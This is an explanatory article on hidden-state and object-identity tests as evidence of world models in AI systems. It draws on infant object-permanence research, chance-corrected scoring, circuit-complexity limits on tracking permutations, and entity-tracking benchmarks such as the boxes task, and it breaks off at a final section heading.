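# Hidden-state and object-identity tests as evidence of an AI system's internal model of the world

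## What the tests measure and how they are scored

In a hidden-state test, an experimenter gives an AI system a partial account of a small world (a story about boxes, a board game, a video of moving cups) and then asks about something in it that the system cannot currently observe, such as where a ball is now or whether a toy is still behind a screen. In the related object-identity test, the system must say which of several similar-looking objects is which after they have moved. Researchers use both to study whether a system has an internal world model, meaning stored information about the state of the world that the system updates as events occur and uses for many different predictions or actions. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in much the same sense, for a model that represents the current state and extrapolates it to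 future ones. A system can answer correctly without a world model, and most of the difficulty in this field is in telling whether a system that answers correctly has one.

### What is hidden, and from whom

In these tests, the "hidden state" is the part of the world state that the system cannot currently observe. The world state is the set of facts about a scene, game or story at one moment, which the test's designers know exactly. When a cup covers a ball, the ball's position is part of the hidden state, but the cup's colour is not. Engineers often use the same term for the numbers inside a neural network, which are also called activations. The two meanings are easy to confuse because both appear in the same papers.

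A question about an unseen object can concern its presence, location, properties or identity. Object permanence, the best-known of the ideas involved, concerns presence. It means treating an object as still existing while it is out of sight. Identity is the subtlest, because "the same" has two everyday meanings. Meltzoff and Moore (1998), in *Object Representation, Identity, and the Paradox of Early Permanence*, distinguish sameness of features, which many objects can share, from numerical identity, which an object has only with itself. For example, cans of Coke at a party look alike, so you can only know which one is yours if you have kept track of where it went.

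Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, set out the criteria adults use to decide whether they have seen one object or two. An object cannot be in two places at once, two objects cannot fill the same space, and objects travel along continuous paths, so two appearances with no possible path between them imply two objects. Adults also use an object's properties, but which changes matter depends on the kind of object. A change of size between two glimpses suggests two chairs, but not two plants. This matters for designing identity tests because a system can match objects by appearance whenever they look different. If the test uses identical cups, the system can tell them apart only by the history of their movements.

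### The common recipe

A script or simulator sets up a world state, applies a series of events to it and records the result. The system receives the start and the events, or a view of them with something blocked. A query then asks about the unseen part, and a program compares the reply with the record. Cohen and Mooney (2026), in *MET-Bench*, a set of tests built on chess, the three-cup shell game and the video game Minecraft, write the task as

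S_T = f(S_0, a_1, a_2, …, a_T)

where S_0 is the initial state, each a is one action, and f is the rule by which actions change the state. Computing S_T from the right-hand side is state tracking, or entity tracking when the state concerns named things. The designer's program applies f itself, so the answer key costs nothing and sequences can be as long as anyone likes.

In a simple example, three cups stand in a row at positions 1 to 3, with a ball under the cup at position 2. The system reads "swap 1 and 2", then "swap 1 and 3", and must say where the ball ends up. The first swap moves the ball from 2 to 1, and the second moves it from 1 to 3, so the answer is 3. If the instructions are reversed, swapping 1 and 3 leaves the ball at 2, and swapping 1 and 2 then moves it to 1. Both versions contain the same words, so a system that only registers which numbers occur, and how often, will give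 the same answer to both and get at least one wrong. A minimal pair is two test items like these that differ only in the fact being tested, which here is the order of the swaps.

Minimal pairs guard against shortcuts, which are cues that yield the right answer without any tracking of the state. Multiple-choice tests also need plausible wrong options, because implausible ones make the right answer easy to guess. Gao and colleagues generate wrong options by rerunning the simulator, either with a different action from the same starting state or with the same action from a different starting state. Every wrong picture therefore shows an outcome the simulator produced under different conditions. Their controlled scenes also exposed at least one odd cue: the models they tested tended to judge that blue objects were moving faster than green ones.

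### From accuracy to evidence

Plain accuracy is the share of items that a system answers correctly. With N equally likely answers, guessing earns 1/N on average, which is one third for three cups and one half for a yes-or-no question, so raw accuracies from different tests do not compare. The usual repair is the chance-corrected score:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On this scale, guessing scores 0 on average and a perfect result scores 1. With three cups, chance accuracy is 0.333, so an accuracy of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 0.10. A system that solved one item in ten and guessed at the rest would average 0.10, but other mixtures of partial skill could produce the same score.

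Even a corrected score of 0.10 may be due to chance. The standard error of an accuracy p over n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.049 for an accuracy of 0.40 on 100 items. The 95 percent range, roughly two standard errors either side, is 0.30 to 0.50, which includes the one third expected from guessing. On the corrected scale, the range is about −0.04 to 0.24. A pure guesser would get 40 or more of the 100 items right about one time in ten. With 500 items, the range around 0.40 narrows to 0.36 to 0.44, and guessing becomes a poor explanation.

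In Cohen and Mooney's shell-game test, nine models had to track ten swaps without written reasoning, with and without worked examples in the prompt, and with the swaps given as text or as images. The 36 resulting scores, each based on 500 items, range from 30.8 to 37.8 percent. The confidence interval for the highest score, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on image swaps, just excludes one third, the score expected from guessing. But about two in 36 sets of pure guesses should fall that far from one third, so the score is weak evidence of tracking.

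The formula also assumes that items are independent, but ten questions about the same video are not. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tests video models on 60 rendered scenes and reports a margin of error of ±0.13 for scores near 0.5. It also notes that successive moments within a clip share the same scenes.

The no-change baseline is the score a system would get by always answering with the initial or last visible state, ignoring whatever happened afterwards. This baseline is high in chess because most pieces have not moved after ten moves. Cohen and Mooney found that the starting position still matches 74.9 percent of squares. When the moves came as images and the model wrote no reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 76.0 percent, which becomes 0.04 when the baseline replaces chance in the formula above. GPT-4.1 scored 67.7 percent, below the baseline. Cohen and Mooney therefore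 also report accuracy on the squares that changed and the share of boards that are entirely correct.

In the cup game, the baseline depends on how the designer draws the swaps. If each of the three possible pairs is equally likely every time, the ball ends up where it started in exactly one third of games, so the no-change rule, which always answers with the starting cup, does no better than guessing. A designer might forbid the same swap twice in a row to avoid dull items. But two different swaps always move the ball away from its starting cup, so in a two-swap game a guesser who avoids that cup scores one half instead of one third.

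### Where the tests come from

The basic design predates the AI systems and comes from work with participants who cannot answer questions. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget hid toys from infants and watched whether they searched. Before about nine months, they would not lift a cloth to reach a toy, though they could perform each movement involved. Piaget concluded that for young infants, an object that disappears ceases to exist. Nine-month-olds do search, but they make a characteristic error, which *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* contrasts with later evidence. After finding an object at place A, they often keep searching there even when they have watched someone hide it at place B, which is the same answer a no-change rule would give.

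Search is a demanding way to reply, however. The infant has to perform one action on the cloth in order to perform another on the toy, and infants under nine months are bad at such sequences in general. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, therefore measured looking instead. Twenty-one infants watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until their looking time had fallen by half. The experimenters then placed a box behind the screen. In the possible event the screen rose 120 degrees, hid the box, stopped against it and came back. In the impossible event it swung through the full 180 degrees, apparently through the space that the box occupied, and on its return revealed the box intact. (A one-way mirror and a duplicate stage produced the illusion.)

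The impossible event repeated the motion that the infants had grown tired of, so an interest in new motion alone should have made them look longer at the possible event. Instead, they looked longer at the impossible one (p = 0.0004). When another 22 infants saw the same motions with the box out of the screen's path, the overall preference disappeared, although those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-old infants assume the box is still there. Psychologists call this method violation of expectation. Its counterpart for AI is the surprise score, which measures how badly a model predicted what it was then shown.

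A variant of the method tests identity. In *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy*, Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed four-month-olds objects moving behind two narrow screens, either continuously or with a break in the path, and then displays of one object or two. In the broken version, an object goes behind one screen, nothing crosses the gap, and a lookalike comes out from behind the other. In an earlier experiment of this design, which Xu and Carey describe, infants looked longer when the screens were removed to reveal a single object, as if they had expected two. Xu and Carey then removed the motion cue by using a single screen, with a toy duck coming out from one side and a ball from the other, in turn. Adults infer two objects. Ten-month-olds gave no sign of doing so, but twelve-month-olds did. In *Object Individuation in Infancy*,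 Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998) examined whether the form of the test could explain such failures, since it requires infants to judge whether two distinct events are consistent with each other, which may be harder than following one event as it unfolds. The form of a test can also cause an AI system to fail it.

### Surprise or novelty

Researchers have disputed ever since whether longer looking shows any expectation about hidden objects. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, challenged the drawbridge result itself. Infants who have not finished taking in a display sometimes prefer the familiar to the new, and the impossible event was the one with the familiar motion. If the infants in the 1985 study still preferred that motion, they would have looked longer at the impossible event even without thinking about the box.

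To separate the explanations, the researchers let three groups of twelve infants each get used to a different event (the full swing with no block, the swing that stops at the block, or the swing through the block). They then tested every infant on all three events and on a short swing without a block. They modelled looking time as a general level adjusted by separate amounts for a change in the swing, a change in whether the block was there, and impossibility. The impossibility term explained nothing that the others had not (p = 0.92). The infants who had the same preparation as in 1985 looked longer at the possible event on average, 18.7 seconds against 13.9, but the difference was not significant. Five of those twelve preferred the familiar swing, and these five reproduced the original pattern. With only twelve infants per group, the null result cannot rule out a modest effect of impossibility.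 But in this design the rival explanations make different predictions for the same infants, which they did not in the original.

Meltzoff and Moore raise a different objection, that an infant may retain a representation of an object and extrapolate its path to the far side of a screen without believing the object is anywhere while it is hidden. A mismatch between that representation and what appears would be enough to make the infant look longer.

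The broadest evidence suggests that unexpectedness affects how long infants look, separately from visual novelty. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants and measured both effects in the same experiments. Infants looked longer at an unexpected event than at an expected one, by 0.29 standard deviations, and longer at a visually new but expected event than at the last familiar one, by 0.24. Age predicted only the size of the first effect, and the habituation procedure predicted only the size of the second. If infants looked longer at unexpected events only because those events were visually new, the same factors should predict both effects. This counts against the novelty objection as a general account of the method. It does not answer that objection for the drawbridge experiment,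 which is not among the 76 studies, and many of those studies concern the actions of agents rather than hidden objects. One of two checks for publication bias also suggested that the effect of unexpectedness is somewhat inflated.

Measures other than looking time have given mixed results. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The violation of expectation paradigm*, describe an experiment in which eleven-month-olds who had seen an object pass through an obstacle tended to bang it, while those who had seen one float in midair tended to drop it. A preference for novelty hardly explains why the infants' responses matched the violations they had seen. But *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (2025) draws its conclusion from the pupil responses of infants aged nine to ten months. Paulus (2022) argues that infant psychology should abandon the violation-of-expectation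 method, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool. AI researchers who borrowed the method face the same problem in interpreting their results.

### What a score can support

Researchers can inspect every number inside an AI system, but they have no such access to an infant's mind. The systems tested are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose adjustable numbers are set by training on data. Most are transformers, which split their input into tokens (fragments of words, or patches of an image or video) and represent each token as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer can update one token's numbers using those of other tokens. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input. A linear probe is a simple classifier, essentially a weighted sum, trained to read one fact from the activations.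 In an intervention, researchers deliberately change activations to see whether the output changes as predicted.

Chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer. This text can hold the state outside the activations, so a model that writes down the ball's position after every swap has to work out only one swap at a time. In Cohen and Mooney's tests, GPT-4.1 scored 32.2 percent on ten swaps described in text without a chain of thought and 99.8 percent with one.

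If a system names the right cup 95 times in 100, the weakest claim this supports is that it answers correctly more often than it would by guessing or by assuming that nothing had changed. This claim is only about outputs, so it would hold even if the system used a shortcut that the designers overlooked.

A stronger claim is that the information is present, meaning that the ball's position can be read from the system's activations or its written notes. A successful probe supports this, provided that control tasks show the probe has not learned the answer by itself. But a system can contain information without using it. Xie and Alanwar studied V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta in which an encoder turns visible frames into activations and a predictor fills in the missing regions. In their rendered scenes, a ball goes into a box and the box closes. A probe could still read the box's contents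 from the encoder's activations 3.5 seconds later, with at least 91 percent accuracy. But half a second after the box closed, the encoder's probe found the ball in the predictor's output for that region in only 2 percent of scenes.

The claim that the system uses the information therefore needs separate evidence, normally from an intervention. A tester changes the stored position from cup 3 to cup 1, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the answer changes to match. Even if it does, the system might use the stored position for only one narrow purpose, such as completing the sentence "the ball is under cup". The strongest claim is that the system uses the same stored position to say where the ball is and which cups are empty, predict what lifting cup 3 will reveal, and guide a hand that reaches for the ball, and that it updates that position at the next swap. Only this claim amounts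 to an internal world model in the full sense, and a single accuracy figure, however high, cannot establish it.

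## What a correct answer requires a system to store

High accuracy limits what a system can have discarded. If the right answer depends on an earlier event, the system must retain some information about that event until the question is asked. How much it must retain is a mathematical question, and parts of the answer hold for systems of any design.

### Which histories a system may merge

A history is everything a system has observed up to some moment. A stored state is sufficient if the system can answer questions as well from it as from the full history. Two histories can therefore share a stored state only if every later question has the same answer after both, including questions asked after the same further events.

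If a ball is under one of three closed cups, swapping cups 1 and 2 twice has the same effect as doing nothing, so a system can store the same thing in both cases. If testers ask only about the ball, the system needs only three possible states, one per position. If the cups hide a ball, a coin and a key, one under each, and testers may ask about any of them, the system needs six states, one per arrangement.

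*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) turns this requirement into a bound on errors. Suppose two histories end with the same view of closed cups, but the same yes-or-no question has opposite answers after them. A system that merges the two histories, storing the same thing for both, responds the same way to both. If it answers yes with probability q, it is right with probability q after one history and 1 − q after the other, which always averages one half. So a system that gets 2 percent of such items wrong can be merging at most 4 percent of the pairs. The bound is weaker when the answers are uncertain. If the better answer is right only with probability 1/2 + γ, a system that merges a fraction m of the pairs falls short of the best possible success rate by at least a fraction 2γm/(1 + 2γ) of that rate. For γ = 0.1 that is a sixth of m, compared with half of m when the answers are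 certain.

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for agents, meaning systems that choose actions. The agent is in one of two environments but isn't told which. Every good strategy passes through a spot that looks the same in both environments but calls for a different action in each. To do nearly as well as possible in both, the agent must arrive at that spot with different memories in each. Suppose its total reward falls short of the best possible by a tenth of what it would lose by taking the wrong action there, after adjusting for how often it reaches the spot and how much it discounts later rewards. If the two environments are equally likely, someone who saw only the agent's memory could then identify the environment at least 90 percent of the time.

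Both proofs show that a system must keep a distinction, but not what form it must keep it in. A complete transcript of events is also a sufficient state, and a transformer has one for as long as the events remain in its input. It can reread every swap when the question arrives, without having tracked the ball before then.

### Beliefs about an uncertain world

When a system cannot know the world state for certain, a sufficient state is its belief, a probability for each possible world state. After each event and observation, the belief changes by the rule

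b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σ_s P(s′ | s) b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, P(s′ | s) is the chance that the event turns s into s′, and P(o | s′) is the chance of observing o if the new state is s′. The sign ∝ means the results must be rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the ball starts under cup 1, and a hand behind a screen swaps cups 1 and 2 with probability 0.5, swaps cups 1 and 3 with probability 0.3, or does nothing with probability 0.2. The probabilities that the ball is under cups 1, 2 and 3 are then (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Someone lifts cup 2 and finds it empty. The chance of seeing this is 1 if the ball is under cup 1 or cup 3, and 0 if it is under cup 2. Multiplying by these chances gives (0.2, 0, 0.3), and rescaling gives (0.4, 0, 0.6). A system that had stored only its best guess, cup 2, would have no reason to prefer cup 3 to cup 1.

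Storing beliefs can take a lot of memory. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) compares the storage needed by networks that update a running list of numbers after each input. When every rearrangement of n items is certain, n − 1 numbers are enough. If the rearrangements are uncertain, a full joint belief needs a probability for each of the n! possible orders. For five items, that is 120 numbers instead of four.

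Ordinary questions reveal little about whether a system has such a belief. Nayebi constructs pairs of worlds in which every yes-or-no question has the same best answer but the probabilities differ. A tester can recover the probabilities by offering the system a choice between a bet on an event and a lottery with known odds, then varying the odds to see where the system switches. If the tester uses ten evenly spaced odds and the system always makes the best choice, the typical error in the estimated probability is at most 0.05.

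Researchers can also look for beliefs in a network's activations. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple source to show why a network trained only to predict the next token might need them. The source repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who joins midway and sees 0 then 1 knows that the random bit comes next. One who sees 1 then 0 can't tell whether the source is about to emit its fixed 0 or its fixed 1. In both cases, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but only the first sequence can be followed by two zeros. A predictor that treated the two sequences as the same would therefore make avoidable errors one step later.

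In Shai and colleagues' main experiment, the source had three hidden states, so a belief about the current state consisted of three probabilities and could be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs that an ideal observer could reach formed a fractal. The researchers trained a transformer on the source's output and fitted a linear map from 64 activations to the three probabilities. The mapped points reproduced the fractal, and a map fitted on 20 percent of the data worked on the other 80 percent. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of beliefs and inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone had not produced the fractal.

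A second source emitted two random bits and then a third that depended on whether the first two matched. Many of the 36 possible beliefs about this source lead to the same next-token prediction. The pattern of beliefs appeared in the activations of all layers together but not in the final layer alone. Distances between representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31).

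This is evidence that small networks trained on small artificial sources contain belief information, but it does not show that the networks use it. Transformers also do not necessarily follow the ideal update. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) traces departures from it to the attention mechanism, through which a transformer combines information from different tokens.

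### Swaps as permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. Each swap is a permutation, and any series of swaps combines into a single permutation. Tracking identical objects means working out that combined permutation, and the difficulty depends on how many objects there are.

With two cups, each swap moves the ball to the other cup. The answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, a property called parity, so a system can count the swaps and ignore their order.

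With three cups, order matters, but a system can still avoid tracking the ball step by step. Swapping positions i and j sends a ball at position p to i + j − p, adding or subtracting 3 where needed to stay between 1 and 3. The rule even covers a ball that the swap does not touch. If c_t is the sum of the two positions swapped at step t, the final position is

p_T = c_T − c_{T−1} + c_{T−2} − … ± p_0 (mod 3)

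For a ball that starts at position 2, "swap 1 and 2" followed by "swap 1 and 3" gives 4 − 3 + 2 = 3. A system could add these terms in any order, or all at once, and get every three-cup game right without representing the ball's intermediate positions.

A more elaborate trick of this kind works for four cups. No such trick is known for five or more, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists.

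### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The reason comes from the theory of circuits, which are networks of simple gates arranged in layers. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The gates in these circuits can count their inputs, and the number of gates can grow no faster than some power of the input length. In NC1, each gate takes a small fixed number of inputs, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Combining swaps is in NC1 because a circuit can merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 swaps take ten rounds.

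For five or more objects, the problem is also NC1-complete, so every problem in NC1 can be translated into it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses permutations as a model system for state tracking for this reason. If a fixed number of layers could solve the problem for five objects at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most researchers think they differ, though the question was still open in August 2026.

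Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, apply this to neural networks. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and earlier work placed transformers within TC0, assuming that the precision of their numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If TC0 and NC1 are different classes, no such transformer can track five identical objects at every length in one pass. Merrill and colleagues prove the same limit for common state-space models, which look well suited to tracking because they update a running summary as they process the input. The limit does not apply to a simple recurrent network, because it applies a nonlinear function to its stored state after every token, or to a state-space model whose update rule depends fully on the current input.

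*Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) extends the result to video. If every object moves less than half the smallest gap between objects from one frame to the next, each pair of consecutive frames determines one permutation, and combining those permutations is an NC1 problem. For the other half of the proof, Liu and Lee turn any list of swaps among five neighbouring objects into a video, so a system that could solve every such video could also solve the abstract problem.

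The difficulty disappears if the objects look different, since a system can then match them by appearance. Liu and Lee place this kind of lookup in AC0, which is weaker than TC0 because its gates cannot count. Similarly, in text, "The book goes into box 2" names the object that moves, so the last mention of the book gives its location. "Alice and Carl trade coins" doesn't identify the coins, so a reader has to know who held which one. Merrill and colleagues show that tracking a chess game is NC1-complete when each move lists only its start and end squares, and note that standard notation, which adds the type of piece, may make it easier.

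Merrill and colleagues also trained networks on sequences of permutations and recorded how many layers each design needed to exceed 90 percent accuracy. A recurrent network needed only one layer at every length they tried. Transformers and two common state-space models, S4 and Mamba, needed more layers as sequences grew. They also needed more layers on an easier problem that fixed-depth circuits can solve, so either these networks cannot express the solution or training does not find it. Poor results at longer lengths are therefore weak evidence that a network has reached the theoretical limit.

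These results don't rule out success on short sequences, because for any given length, some fixed number of layers is enough. Pairwise merging handles ten swaps in four rounds. If each round took two layers, a 60-layer network could combine about a billion swaps. The video models that Liu and Lee tested scored close to chance with only two to four objects, so NC1-completeness cannot explain those failures. Liu and Lee suggest that learning is part of the problem. When they trained a model on final answers alone, it never beat chance, perhaps because no small part of the input gives a clue to the answer, so training has no partial solution to improve.

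### Written steps as outside storage

When a model writes a chain of thought, each token becomes input to the next pass, so the sequential computation between the first swap and the answer can grow with the length of the text. Liu and Lee cite proofs that transformers can solve inherently sequential problems if they write enough steps. This is consistent with Cohen and Mooney's finding that GPT-4.1 went from guessing to near-perfect accuracy when it wrote out its reasoning.

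Writing out intermediate steps reduces what a model's activations must store only if those steps record the state. A sentence such as "The cups move around" gives the model extra forward passes but doesn't record where the ball is. When the text records each position, the activations need to hold that position only long enough to write the next one. A correct answer then shows that the model and the written steps together kept track of the ball.

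### Agents that reach many goals

These results concern where things are, but a world model also includes the rule by which actions change the state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned this rule, in the sense that an outsider can reconstruct it from the agent's choices.

The proof assumes a world with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed rules for how the state changes. The agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same situation. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

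To extract the rule, a tester offers either-or goals. Suppose that pushing a cup moves it to the intended spot 70 percent of the time. The tester asks for ten pushes and lets the agent's first action commit it to "at most k successes" or "more than k". For k = 6, "more than 6" has a 65 percent chance of coming true, so a good agent chooses it. For k = 7, "at most 7" is the better choice, with a 62 percent chance. The agent therefore switches between 6 and 7, which puts the success rate near 0.7. The general guarantee for a transition with true probability P and estimate P̂ is

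|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.10 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action does not need to have learned the rule at all.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random world of 20 states. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the rule with low average error. They caution that although the agent's choices contain the information, the agent may not use it to plan.

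The theorem is weaker evidence about hidden states than its title suggests, because its agent sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that assumption and also allows random choices, provided δ is below one half. The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no time limit, so after its first choice the agent can wander at random until the required events have happened. It needs to know the odds, but it doesn't need to track any hidden state, including its own location, or notice when it has reached a goal. If the goals referred to observations instead of true states, a completely blind agent could be optimal while knowing nothing about the world.

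Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* to the assumption that an agent is competent across all goals. They prove that if an agent is not optimal and its choices depend only on the current state and the goal, then for any level of relative success, there is a sufficiently long goal on which the agent falls below it. They propose certifying one transition at a time, and their error bound shrinks as 1/n when δ is small, faster than the original bound's 1/√n. But their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it suits simulated worlds better than unfamiliar ones.

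Nayebi's approach is closer to hidden-state tests. It requires only good average performance and applies directly to memory. But it guarantees only that memory stores the distinctions the tasks test, so an agent that is never asked about the coin does not need to track it.

### Success at every length and on a finite test

Suppose a system with a fixed amount of memory reads each swap once and correctly answers every question about five hidden objects, however many swaps there are. It cannot store every swap, because there are ten possible swaps of five positions, so each takes about 3.3 bits to record and the record grows without limit. The current arrangement always takes about 6.9 bits. Some different sequences of swaps must therefore leave the system's memory in the same state, and this can happen only if they end in the same arrangement. The memory would have to encode the current arrangement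 in some form and update it after every swap.

Any real test has a longest sequence, and up to that length a system may answer correctly without tracking the objects as they move. It may have enough memory to store a transcript of the swaps, enough layers to combine them all at the end, or a formula like the one for three cups. Longer sequences and questions about more of the objects make some of these alternatives harder to use, though a transformer that can reread its whole input always has the transcript.

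A finite test can still put an upper limit on how often a system merges histories. If a system makes no errors on 1,000 independent items drawn from pairs with opposite answers, its true error rate is probably below 0.3 percent, which by Nayebi's bound would mean that it merges fewer than 0.6 percent of such pairs. This result applies only to histories and questions like those in the test.

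## Questions about unseen changes in text

Hidden-state tests are easy to write in text, but it is also easy to fill them with questions that can be answered without tracking any changes. One example that shaped later work is Alchemy, a set of stories about seven beakers of coloured liquid. Each story describes the beakers, then gives instructions such as pouring one into another or draining one. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas trained a probe on the activations of two language models, T5 and BART, as they processed these stories. The probe correctly predicted the contents of 75 to 76 percent of the beakers, which suggested that the models were tracking them.

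Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, sorted those results by what had happened to each beaker. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7 percent of the probed states were the same as at the start. Another 24.9 percent were beakers that had started with some liquid and ended up empty. An instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" often gives these cases away, whatever the beaker held before. Together, the two kinds of easy case made up 87.6 percent of the data. The probe was right on 86.8 percent of them and on 3.1 percent of the rest, so its overall accuracy was

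0.876 × 0.868 + 0.124 × 0.031 = 0.760 + 0.004 = 0.764

The beakers that required tracking contributed less than half a percentage point.

Nearly all of the probe's gain over the no-change baseline comes from beakers that ended up empty. Comparing the total with the baseline would not have revealed this. On a scale where the baseline, 62.7 percent, is 0 and a perfect result is 1, the probe's score is 0.37, which looks like partial tracking.

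The reanalysis does not prove that the models failed to track the beakers. Alchemy also requires arithmetic and knowledge of how colours mix, and a probe can miss information that a model has. Kim and Schuster therefore designed a simpler task and scored the models' own answers.

### The boxes task

Each story in the boxes task starts by listing the contents of seven numbered boxes. The objects come from a list of 100 everyday things. Each box holds about two objects at the start and never more than three. Up to twelve operations follow, each of which puts new objects into a box, removes some, or moves some from one box to another. The text ends with a phrase such as "Box 2 contains", which the model must complete.

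Suppose Box 1 holds a book, Box 2 an apple, and Box 3 a bell and a watch. Someone moves the book to Box 2, removes the apple from Box 2, and then moves the watch to Box 2. The right answer for Box 2 is the book and the watch. An answer must name every object in the box and no others, in any order, so "the book" and "the apple, the book and the watch" both score nothing.

The program generates a question about each of the seven boxes at the start and after every operation, so a story with twelve operations yields 7 × 13 = 91 questions. Most of them concern boxes that have changed little or not at all. Kim and Schuster therefore report accuracy separately by the number of operations that affected the box, from zero to seven. They also separate boxes that ended with their original contents from those that did not.

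The baseline for the models is a guesser that names zero to three objects at random, choosing only from those the text has mentioned in the same clause as the box. If the text has mentioned four objects with a box, the guesser has 15 possible answers. If it chose from all 14 objects in a typical opening description, it would have 470.

Kim and Schuster set four rules for tests of this kind:

1. The final states should not resemble patterns that a model is likely to have met in training. Eggs often end up in a bowl, for instance, so a model could guess that without following the recipe.
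2. No single word or phrase should reveal the state, as "drain" did in Alchemy.
3. Any examples used for demonstration or training should share few words with the test items.
4. A model should not be able to answer by slotting new object names into a story from its training set. No training story therefore has the same number of objects in each box at the start as a test story.

Three harder variants block further shortcuts. The first uses different wording in the demonstrations and the test, with "containers" in place of "boxes" and unusual objects such as a furby. The second adds the operation "move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2", which does not name the objects that move. The third can include both a big brain and a small brain, and the text says only "the brain" when the relevant box holds just one. In the last two variants, a model must work out what the box held at that moment to interpret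 an operation.

### Early results and the effect of code

In the main 2023 comparison, only OpenAI's GPT-3.5 consistently beat the guessing baseline on boxes whose contents had changed. Its accuracy fell as the number of operations increased but was still above 25 percent after seven. GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description, so Flan-T5 scored well on boxes whose final contents matched their initial contents and close to zero on the others. Changing the wording only slightly reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy, but on the two variants that depend on context, its accuracy dropped quickly towards the baseline.

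Kim and Schuster also trained T5, a much smaller model, on the task. It became nearly perfect on new stories of the same form, but did no better than the guesser when trained on stories with at most two operations and different wording from the test. A high score after training on a task may show skill at only a narrow version of it.

The GPT-3.5 models had trained on large amounts of computer code, which requires programmers to track the values of variables. The GPT-3 models had not, and they did worse. But OpenAI had published little about how else the two groups differed. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) therefore compared open models with versions of the same models that had additional training on code. The extra training clearly helped the versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters (a network's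 adjustable numbers) and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion. It helped the smallest Llama 2 and Google's Gemma only slightly. Extra training on mathematics did not consistently help. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama tuned to follow instructions, scored 64.9 percent on boxes affected by at least one operation.

The code models had also trained for longer, by 500 billion tokens for Code Llama and 2 trillion for DeepSeek-Coder. No model was trained on an equal amount of additional ordinary text, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from code.

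One of the mathematics comparisons shows how an overall score can mislead. Llama 7B answered 28.7 percent of all questions correctly, and a version with extra training on arithmetic answered 27.6 percent. But on boxes affected by at least one operation, the arithmetic version scored slightly higher, with 5.9 percent against 4.3 percent, though neither model beat the guesser. The original model led overall only because it was better at copying the contents of untouched boxes.

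### A shortcut that the rules missed

The original boxes stories contain only one object of each type. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that this allows another shortcut. Their study of activations suggested that models mark a removed object as gone from the whole world instead of from one box, which never causes an error when there is only one object of that type.

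They wrote three new kinds of story, 300 of each, in which it does. In one, Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a pill, and someone removes the pill from Box 0. Code Llama 13B wrongly omitted the pill from the contents of Box 3 in 56 percent of cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 27 percent. In another, a peach leaves one box and later goes into a different one. Code Llama 13B omitted the peach from the second box's contents in 62 percent of cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 1 percent.

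Failure rates were highest, at 84 and 49 percent, when the text said to remove a hat from a box that had never held it while the hat was in another box. This is the least convincing of the three tests, because a reader might reasonably assume that the instruction gave the wrong box number. The story with two pills doesn't have this ambiguity, and it is close to a minimal pair with the original task, in which the same instruction would have been harmless.

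### Stories about tidying a room

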